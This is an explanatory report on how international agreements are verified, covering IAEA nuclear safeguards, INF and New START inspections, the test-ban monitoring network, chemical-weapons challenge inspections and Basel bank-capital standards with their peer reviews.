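In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its chances of finding undeclared activities. It could carry out some of the programme's proposals under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for the rest. So in 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that states can adopt as a supplement to their safeguards agreements.

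In addition to its stock of purified material, a state with an Additional Protocol reports on its uranium mines and ore concentration plants, uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting, and certain nuclear waste that is no longer under safeguards. It also identifies buildings used for specified activities related to the fuel cycle. Inspectors gain access to places beyond the declared nuclear plants, and multi-entry visas make it easier for them to travel at short notice.

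These reports make it harder to hide a whole programme. For instance, a secret enrichment plant needs uranium. If a state's mines produce much more than its declared plants use and its customers report buying combined, the agency can ask where the rest went. The state could also lie about the mines, but it would then have to keep more false records consistent with satellite images, trade figures and what inspectors see.

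The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Another 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to an EU statement to the agency's Board (2026). The EU regards the protocol and a comprehensive agreement together as the current standard for verification under the NPT, but a state can belong to the treaty without the protocol.

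Some states volunteer more information than they have to. Krawec describes a scheme under which they can report exports of uranium concentrate, shipping routes, and transactions too small for compulsory reporting. The Additional Protocol requires a report once a year, but states can send voluntary reports every quarter or every month.

### From evidence to a yearly conclusion

About once a year, analysts in the agency's safeguards department assess each state's nuclear programme as a whole. They compare three kinds of information, which Krawec lists as the state's own reports, data the agency collects in the field, and other material such as news, scientific papers and information from other states. A false statement in one kind may conflict with something in another.

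An internal database searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility and uses AI to predict its relevance. Analysts, who each cover a set of countries, then confirm or discard the items by hand. Krawec estimates that this takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. This monitoring is cheap compared with sending inspectors abroad and needs no permission from the state. But it can find only published information, so it is least useful in countries that publish little.

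The analysts also work out how each state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons material. A state might, for example, divert declared spent fuel, secretly process it at a declared reprocessing plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. For each route, they estimate how long the state would need with its present skills and equipment. They class a route of two years or less as near term and one of five years or more as long term. Short routes that use plutonium or highly enriched uranium receive the most frequent and intensive checks.

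The IAEA's older criteria, from 1988 to 1995, were more uniform. They set the frequency of inspections by the type of plant and the material in it, on the assumption that any state might be able to turn stolen material into a weapon. By mid-2025, the agency had applied a refined version of the newer method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of yearly field visits stayed the same or fell.

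The newer method is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, and the agency had to make it fit within existing resources. It also depends more on analysts' judgement. They do not try to guess a government's intentions, but if they underestimate its technical ability, they may plan too few checks on its quickest route to a bomb.

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its staff collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The field verifications average about 16 per state, though the agency concentrates them where the most sensitive material is.

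The strongest result a state can receive is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Only states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can qualify. The agency must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hid material elsewhere. The conclusion is a judgement that the evidence gives no cause for concern. The agency can then reduce some routine checks at the state's declared plants, which rewards openness but makes a mistaken conclusion more serious.

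The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for a state in 1999, and it reports that Morocco first received it in 2024. According to the EU's statement, 75 states received it for 2025. The agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

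For states without an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. NEI Magazine notes that for India, Israel and Pakistan, the conclusion covers only the material, plants and other items that they have placed under safeguards. The agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several plants in Iran.

Some of the remaining gaps are in states with little or no nuclear material. These states can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual duties. The original version released them from filing an initial inventory and suspended the agency's right to carry out checks. The Board decided in 2005 to replace this version, but 13 states still had it in June 2025. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states because it has no full declaration from them and no right to check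 one.

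## On-site inspection and remote monitoring

Agreements that allow inspections set out who may call for a visit, how much warning the host gets, and what the inspectors may look at and record. These terms affect both how likely inspectors are to catch violations and how much they risk exposing unrelated secrets.

### The terms of a visit

The IAEA schedules routine visits to declared nuclear plants. Baker gives the usual interval as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. A state may reject individual inspectors, and its agreement normally confines routine visits to certain points in the plant. If the state has an Additional Protocol, inspectors can also ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. The state may then insist on managed access, which lets it protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

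The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on more detailed terms in the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could make a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year at sites listed in the treaty, without giving a reason. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. They could search for up to 24 hours, while colleagues at the exits checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

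The host could refuse to open any space too small to hold an item covered by the treaty. It could also refuse to open the canister of a permitted missile, though inspectors could measure the canister and test it with radiation detectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how neutron measurements distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had a different warhead arrangement.

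Inspectors could not take their own photographs. On request, an escort took them with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. An inspector and an escort both signed every measurement. If they could not agree on what an object was, the question went into the inspection report with the photograph, so both governments had the same record to argue from.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

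The Soviet Union continued to assemble the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow, where it had also assembled the SS-20. The SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres on the SS-20. But according to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

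The treaty therefore let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gate, day and night, for up to thirteen years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day 21 Soviet inspectors reached a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Although the United States was not assembling a lookalike missile, it opened Magna so that both sides would have the same inspection rights.

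Soviet officials at Votkinsk had to declare any large, heavy shipment before it reached the gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure each vehicle, and they let it pass if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. If the officials said a large vehicle carried something other than a missile, they had to prove it. If it carried a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

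If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. With four disguised missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be 35 percent. The X-ray system was meant to detect the disguised missiles that random checks would miss, by checking every missile that left.

The X-ray system was not working until March 1990, 21 months after the inspectors arrived. The Federation of American Scientists history describes a dispute that month over whether it was ready for use. A railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the car for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking it away, and the American commander had the canister opened before it left. Two more missiles left that day without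 being scanned.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. The system was running by the end of the month. Until then, the Americans lacked a check that the treaty entitled them to, but they could still weigh and measure every railcar and open some of the canisters.

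Permanent monitoring was also hard on the people who did it. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave, with no guarantee of approval.

Inspectors also checked the treaty's other provisions. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that the Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, and that inspectors checked these declarations in the first 90 days. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and later 10. Over thirteen years the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. The quotas allowed each side only 185 short-notice inspections in total, so most American inspections had other purposes, such as watching missiles being destroyed.

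INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had specified, although its ban on the missiles had no end date. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* notes that monitoring continued at Votkinsk under START I, but not at Magna.

Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to an American intelligence account in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. An observer could conclude that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range only by comparing the two sets of tests.

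Russia denied this and displayed the missile's canister in January 2019. American officials replied that nobody could tell from a canister how far the missile would fly. The old inspections would probably not have helped much either, since they covered only listed sites and relied on features such as length and weight.

### New START and the loss of inspections

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that some of the new inspections covered what had previously taken two. Ten a year could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors checked both the declared data and the number of warheads on a missile. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons.

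Between visits, the two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says they exchanged an average of five or six notifications a day. If Russia reported moving a bomber to a base, the United States could use satellites or inspectors to check whether it was there. They also exchanged flight data from up to five missile launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

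The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections never resumed. Russia blocked them in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). On 28 February 2023, Russia formally suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

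Russia and the United States disagreed about whether Russia could suspend New START. *End of New START*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that Russia relied on a general rule of treaty law that permits suspension unless a treaty forbids it. On that view, Russia still had to respect the numerical limits but did not have to allow inspections. The United States called the suspension invalid, and the State Department refused to certify that Russia was complying in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

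Without inspections, American officials had to estimate the number of deployed Russian warheads from satellites and other intelligence. They concluded that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They saw no large-scale activity above the limits. Inspections would have let the Americans compare declared numbers with actual missiles, though they would not have produced a complete count either.

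As in the 1970s, a government could also add warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that about half of the 400 deployed US land-based missiles, which carry one warhead each, could carry three. America's submarine missiles carry four or five on average and could carry eight.

New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not accept. In June 2023 the United States was still notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 (State Department, 2023). Those notices reduce the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they do not limit either country's arsenal.

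Each country can still watch the other with its own satellites. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal to base a future agreement on satellite monitoring, with states using national or commercial satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This would be easier to accept than foreign inspectors, but would probably leave the number of warheads on each missile uncertain.

Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control, reports that no negotiations had begun by December. Washington wants China to join any new treaty. China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States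 and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### Protecting satellites from interference

Several American-Soviet treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Baker's examples of banned conduct are jamming a satellite and hiding mobile missiles under nets. Some treaties also required a state to make its weapons easier to see, for instance by opening the roofs of missile shelters for satellites.

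START I applied the same idea to missile tests. A missile in flight sends its engineers data by radio, and the other side can listen in to learn what the missile can do. The treaty banned encrypting or jamming this data, but exempted up to 11 tests a year. Without such a ban, a state could hide the real data and hand over invented figures.

Governments find it fairly easy to promise not to interfere with each other's remote monitoring. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled non-interference as "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement". Both sides already had satellites overhead, and this promise did not require either to admit anyone to a base. The rules still allowed ordinary secrecy. New START's ban on concealment, for example, did not apply to shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

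### Who inspects whom

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database from Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases.

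These percentages are consistent with inspectors coming from an international organisation in 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in larger treaties. The difference is large, but there are few cases, and several may come from the same treaty. Even in the larger treaties, more than half of the mechanisms did not use inspectors from an international organisation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a practical reason for the difference. Two governments can organise visits to each other, but a hundred would struggle to organise visits between every pair. A neutral inspectorate needs only one set of visits, and a state it finds in violation cannot so easily dismiss the finding as a rival's propaganda.

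International inspectorates also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. Rival powers had less need for shared equipment because they could rely on their own satellites. All ten of the database's clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, are in two-party treaties, as are all seven of its bans on concealment. The database omits at least one non-interference clause, in the test-ban treaty.

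### The test-ban network

The CTBTO relies entirely on remote monitoring because its staff cannot yet inspect anything on site. Its planned network consists of 337 facilities, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
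| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Eleven stations can cover the oceans because sound travels very far under water. The network also depends on hosts in remote places. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) counts 21 facilities in Australia, the third most of any country, and their coverage extends across the Southern Ocean to Antarctica.

After an underground explosion, analysts locate it from the times at which the shock waves reach different stations. They then use the shape of the waves to distinguish it from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces a different mix of waves.

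Seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces much the same waves. For proof, analysts look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through rock. If a station detects some, they use weather records to trace the air back to its possible source. Medical isotope factories and nuclear reactors also release xenon, so analysts compare the amounts of its different isotopes to help distinguish these sources from an explosion.

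North Korea carried out six announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The seismic stations detected all of them, including the first, which was very small and took place when the network was only partly built. Xenon detection was less consistent. A station in Canada picked up traces about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test.

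This is a good record for seismic detection, though North Korea was not trying to hide its tests. A small explosion muffled in a cavity at a well-sealed site would be harder to identify, because the stations might register only a faint, ambiguous tremor. Even once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve an inspection to settle the matter.

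### How repeated checks add up

Repeated inspections add up by much the same arithmetic as the sampling of plutonium containers. If each check independently finds a violation with probability *q*, the chance that *k* checks all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each visit had a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden missile, New START's 18 visits a year would have a 60 percent chance of finding it within a year and a 99 percent chance within five years.

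Checks are rarely independent, however, because a method that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the missile is somewhere inspectors are not allowed to go, and that if it is at a site they can visit, each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The average chance per visit is still 5 percent, but 18 visits now have only a 42 percent chance of finding the missile, and no number of visits can raise that above 50 percent.

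At that point, adding a different kind of check can help more than further visits. If satellites had a 50 percent chance of spotting the missile at a forbidden site, the chance of finding it after many visits would rise to about 75 percent. Satellites can help this much even if they are no better than the inspectors, as long as they don't have the same blind spots.

A host can also make checks less independent by learning how inspectors work. If they always visit the largest bases first, or never return to a site, the host knows where to put the missile. For this reason, Baker recommends choosing sites at random and giving short notice. Some dependence can help inspectors, though. If the missile stays at one of 36 sites and a visit there always finds it, inspectors who visit 18 different sites have a 50 percent chance of finding it. If they picked a site at random each time, they would repeat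 some visits, and the chance would fall to 40 percent.

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, which were the IAEA's checks with an Additional Protocol, the later American-Russian inspection systems and the test-ban network. All of them combined several methods. The record is encouraging, but any undiscovered violations would be missing from it.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

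The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member that suspects a violation to request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

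The host can still limit what inspectors see once they arrive. Under the convention's rules on managed access, it may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to test samples only for chemicals relevant to the convention, or to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

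The OPCW must give the host state at least 12 hours' notice before an inspection team lands, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the area it wants to inspect. These rules make it easier for a state with commercial or military secrets to accept inspections, but they also give a cheater some time. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, which makes it harder to remove large equipment, but they cannot stop someone from cleaning a room.

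No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States has publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty but has not requested such an inspection. The OPCW dealt with Syria's chemical weapons through other procedures.

One reason may be that the accuser has a lot to lose. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival is hiding weapons at a site, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if the weapons were there. The inspection then has only a 30 percent chance of proving the accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating falls only to 43 percent, but the rival can present the result as proof of its innocence. The accuser may also have revealed how it learned about the site, and it may be asked to open its own laboratories to inspection in return.

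Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to a further political obstacle: states do not request challenge inspections against violators that have a great power as their patron. They conclude that a verification system should not depend on a government's willingness to make an accusation. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody has carried it out.

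Short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty and New START largely avoided implying wrongdoing, because each side had a yearly quota and used it routinely. However, the quotas covered only sites on an agreed list, while a challenge inspection can go anywhere.

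## Bank capital standards and the review of national rules

The Basel Committee leaves national supervisors to inspect banks, which largely avoids the conflict between access and secrecy that arises in arms control. A supervisor can demand a domestic bank's records, question its managers and order it to raise capital, and foreign officials rarely need to see the bank's files. In Britain, a bank needs permission from the national supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, to calculate its risks with its own model.

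### One bank and its risk weights

Basel III, the set of standards that the committee agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis, centres on one ratio:

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, is mainly money shareholders have paid in and profits the bank has kept. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a factor that reflects its risk.

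Under Basel III, a bank's common equity must be at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A conservation buffer of 2.5 percent brings the normal requirement to 7 percent. A bank that uses part of the buffer can stay open but must limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. The largest banks, and banks in countries with a credit boom, must hold more capital.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5.6 billion of common equity. The table gives two sets of invented risk weights for its assets, one from a standard list and one from the bank's own model.

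| Asset | Amount | Standard weight | Weighted amount | Model's weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | $10bn | 0% | $0bn | 0% | $0bn |
| Mortgages | $40bn | 50% | $20bn | 25% | $10bn |
| Company loans | $50bn | 100% | $50bn | 60% | $30bn |
| Total | $100bn | | $70bn | | $40bn |

With the standard weights, the ratio is 5.6 ÷ 70, or 8 percent. The 7 percent requirement comes to $4.9 billion, so the bank has $0.7 billion to spare. If it lost $1 billion, its ratio would fall to about 6.6 percent, and it would have to limit dividends.

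With the model's weights, the ratio is 5.6 ÷ 40, or 14 percent, although the bank has raised no capital and its loans are the same. Under this rule alone, it could now pay half its common equity to shareholders and still have a ratio of 7 percent. A fall of 2.8 percent in the value of its assets would then wipe out the remaining equity. Basel III guards against such extremes with a cruder limit, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights.

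The lower weights may still be right. A bank that lends only to very safe companies should need less capital than one that lends to weak ones, and a standard list may not distinguish between them. But the bank also profits from a low estimate, so its supervisor has to judge whether the model is accurate.

### Thirty-two banks assess the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) used confidential data from 67 banks and found average risk weights ranging from 11 to 62 percent. A bank with a low average might have safe assets or a model that underestimates risk. To separate the two explanations, the committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same borrowers.

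The list contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. For each borrower, a bank reported its estimate of the chance of default. Banks with the most advanced models also estimated the share of the money they would lose after a default. In most cases the committee told them to assume the same type of unsecured loan, so that different answers would come from the methods of banks and their supervisors rather than from differences between loans. Banks answered only for borrowers to which they had exposure, so they were reporting estimates they already used to calculate their capital.

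The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier, but not about how risky they were. Some gave lower default estimates to borrowers from their own region. They disagreed most about governments. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. A modelled risk weight is proportional to this estimate, so if two banks agree on everything else, but one expects to lose 45 percent and the other 15 percent, the first will set a weight three times as high.

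The committee then calculated how a capital ratio of 10 percent would change if each bank replaced its own weights with the group's median. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed between 9 and 11 percent. For the other ten, it moved by as much as two percentage points in either direction, so a bank that reported 10 percent might have had only 8 percent by its peers' estimates.

This calculation assumes that a bank's answers were typical of all its lending to governments, banks and companies. On average, the test borrowers accounted for less than 10 percent of the banks' company lending, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks' actual portfolios, the committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to real differences in their assets.

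An unusual estimate was not necessarily wrong. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had few past losses on which to base their estimates. The study team visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied data about medium-sized companies to very large ones. Others had used their judgement to adjust their figures for missing data.

The Basel Committee also acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk. Comparing banks can therefore identify outliers but cannot reveal an error that all the banks share. A supervisor who doubts a bank's estimate of default may have to wait years for the evidence, whereas an IAEA inspector who doubts a plutonium record can measure the container.

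### A floor under the models

In December 2017 the committee completed Basel III with a set of changes that included an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled total) and (0.725 × standard total)

For the bank in the example, 72.5 percent of $70 billion is $50.75 billion. The bank must use this figure because it is higher than the modelled $40 billion, and its ratio falls from 14 percent to 11 percent. It now needs about $3.55 billion of common equity to meet the 7 percent requirement, compared with $2.8 billion without the floor.

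The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) sets out Britain's version of the 2017 changes. It cites the "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights that the committee noted in 2017. The authority expects the floor to put banks on a more equal footing.

The floor weakens the link between capital and risk, because once it applies to a bank, only the standard weights affect the bank's requirement. The bank in the example could replace some of its safest company loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight, and it would need no more capital as long as its modelled total stayed below $50.75 billion. The 2013 study warned of a trade-off between comparable figures and accurate ones. It also identified some value in banks using different methods, since banks that all measure risk the same way may all react to trouble the same way.

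### Grading national rules

Governments could still undermine a common formula by writing different versions of it into law. In 2012 the committee started the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which monitors whether members adopt the standards on time and whether their rules match the agreed text. It also studies whether banks in different countries get similar results, as in the exercise with 32 banks.

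To assess a jurisdiction, officials from other members compare its rules with the Basel text, one component at a time, and discuss the differences with its regulators. They grade each component, and then the whole set of rules, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* defines "largely compliant" as missing only minor provisions, with limited effects on financial stability and fair competition. A jurisdiction that fails to meet key provisions can be graded "materially non-compliant".

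The European Union received that grade in December 2014. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) covered the nine EU countries then on the committee, including the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*, the reviewers found eight of the fourteen components compliant and four largely compliant. They rated the rules on banks' own credit models materially non-compliant, and rated as non-compliant the rules on the risk that the other party to a financial contract will default.

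Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, says the lowest grade resulted from an EU exemption for certain derivatives, which are contracts such as interest-rate swaps. A derivative can lose value for a bank when the customer's finances weaken, even if the customer never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this loss, but the EU had exempted contracts with certain customers.

The United States was largely compliant overall but also had two materially non-compliant components. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) reported that Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada had all earned the top grade. The EU and the United States had the lowest grades and the most at stake. Of the 30 banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system, the article noted, 14 had their headquarters in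 the EU and eight in the United States.

The EU faced no penalty. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) welcomed the EU's commitment to move towards the standards, including a plan to limit the use of standard risk weights for government debt over time. But the EU kept the derivatives exemption when it later rewrote its capital rules. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would exempt American banks' client-facing derivatives from the same type of charge.

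### Reviewing supervision as well as rules

The programme compares the text of national rules with the standard, so a good grade does not guarantee safe banks. A country could copy the standard exactly but employ too few supervisors to enforce it, or let them approve doubtful models.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looks more closely at enforcement. In its Financial Sector Assessment Program, a visiting team tests how a country's banks would cope with a severe recession or a market crash. The team may also examine whether supervisors have the powers, staff and independence they need, and compare their practice with a separate set of Basel principles for supervision. The IMF reviews the countries with the most important financial sectors about every five years. The World Bank joins reviews of developing and emerging economies.

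In a country peer review, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) typically examines what one member has done about problems the IMF found. In a thematic review, it compares all members on a single subject. In October 2026, the FSB published a thematic review of public backstops, which are arrangements for lending public money to a failing bank while the authorities restructure it.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board and its former head of supervision, said in a dissent that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent and weakened its supervisory practices (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*). A comparison of texts would miss this change. An IMF team could examine the effects, but it might not visit for several years, and neither the IMF nor the FSB could order the Federal Reserve to hire more staff.

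### Nine years after the agreement

The committee's members planned to start applying the 2017 changes in January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. As of early December 2026, the world's main financial centres are still at different stages of applying them.

The European Union has applied most of the changes since January 2025. It is phasing in the output floor, which started at 50 percent and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. In 2025 it postponed the new rules on market risk for a second time, to January 2027. Market risk is the danger that a bank's traded assets will lose value.

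The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026, and most take effect on 1 January 2027. Rules for banks' own models of market risk follow a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority says it had earlier delayed the whole package by a year because it was uncertain when other major jurisdictions would act and was concerned about competitiveness and growth. MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026) reports that the extra year for the models was also meant to keep Britain in line with other jurisdictions.

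The United States has yet to adopt its version. Regulators first proposed a full version in July 2023, when Barr was head of supervision at the Federal Reserve. Banking Dive, a trade publication, reports that this proposal would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19 percent, and a later plan by 9 percent. Neither took effect, and regulators issued a new package in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's board approved it for public comment by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month.

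Barr counted more than 20 material ways in which the new package was weaker than Basel III. One concerns market risk. Basel III lets a bank calculate its capital requirement with its own model but sets a floor based on the standard method. The American proposal drops this floor and uses the standard result as a cap instead, so a bank's model could cut its requirement well below the standard figure but could never raise it above that figure.

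Other parts of the package are stricter than Basel III. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the largest banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk, which removes the problem that the 2013 study found there. The law firm says these new risk rules alone would raise the common equity that large banks need by 1.4 percent, but the requirement falls by 4.8 percent once changes to stress tests and to the surcharge for the largest banks are included. A review of the Basel risk rules alone would therefore be misleading about how much capital American banks will need, because most of the relief comes from other decisions.

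### Do governments comply only when it suits their banks?

One explanation for the spread of the Basel standards is that compliance can lower a bank's borrowing costs. Investors cannot examine a bank's loans, so they rely on its capital ratio, and they may charge more to lend to the bank if they distrust the rules behind that ratio. After the EU's poor grade in 2014, the credit rating agency Fitch argued that full compliance would be difficult but would help restore investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also described compliance as being in the EU's long-term interest.

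Foreign regulators can reward compliance too. A bank that operates abroad needs the host country's permission, and a host that distrusts the bank's home rules can require it to hold extra capital locally. Barr gives this as a reason for the United States to adopt the standards, because foreign regulators would then see that American banks were subject to strong enough rules.

A more sceptical explanation is that governments adopt the standards their banks will accept and leave out the rest. The EU's derivatives exemption fits this view, since the EU kept it despite the committee's lowest grade and a complete revision of the rules. The American record also fits, because proposals that would have substantially raised requirements failed, and the one now close to adoption comes with an overall reduction.

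The sceptics have the better evidence on costly details, because theirs comes from what European and American governments actually did. Fitch, Bruegel and Barr describe the benefits they expect from compliance, but they do not measure how much more a bank pays to borrow when its country gets a bad grade. There is an innocent explanation for some of the EU's deviations, however. The EU applies its rules to thousands of small lenders as well as to internationally active banks, and some provisions that suit a global bank do not suit a local one.

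Self-interest does not fully explain how jurisdictions apply the standards. By mid-2014, six jurisdictions, including Singapore and Brazil, had adopted the earlier standards closely enough to receive the top grade. Britain completed its rules in January 2026, while the American ones were still uncertain. Even the American package follows the Basel design in many respects, and Barr supported those parts of it. Peer review seems to help keep national rules broadly similar, but to have little power over a large jurisdiction that wants an exception.

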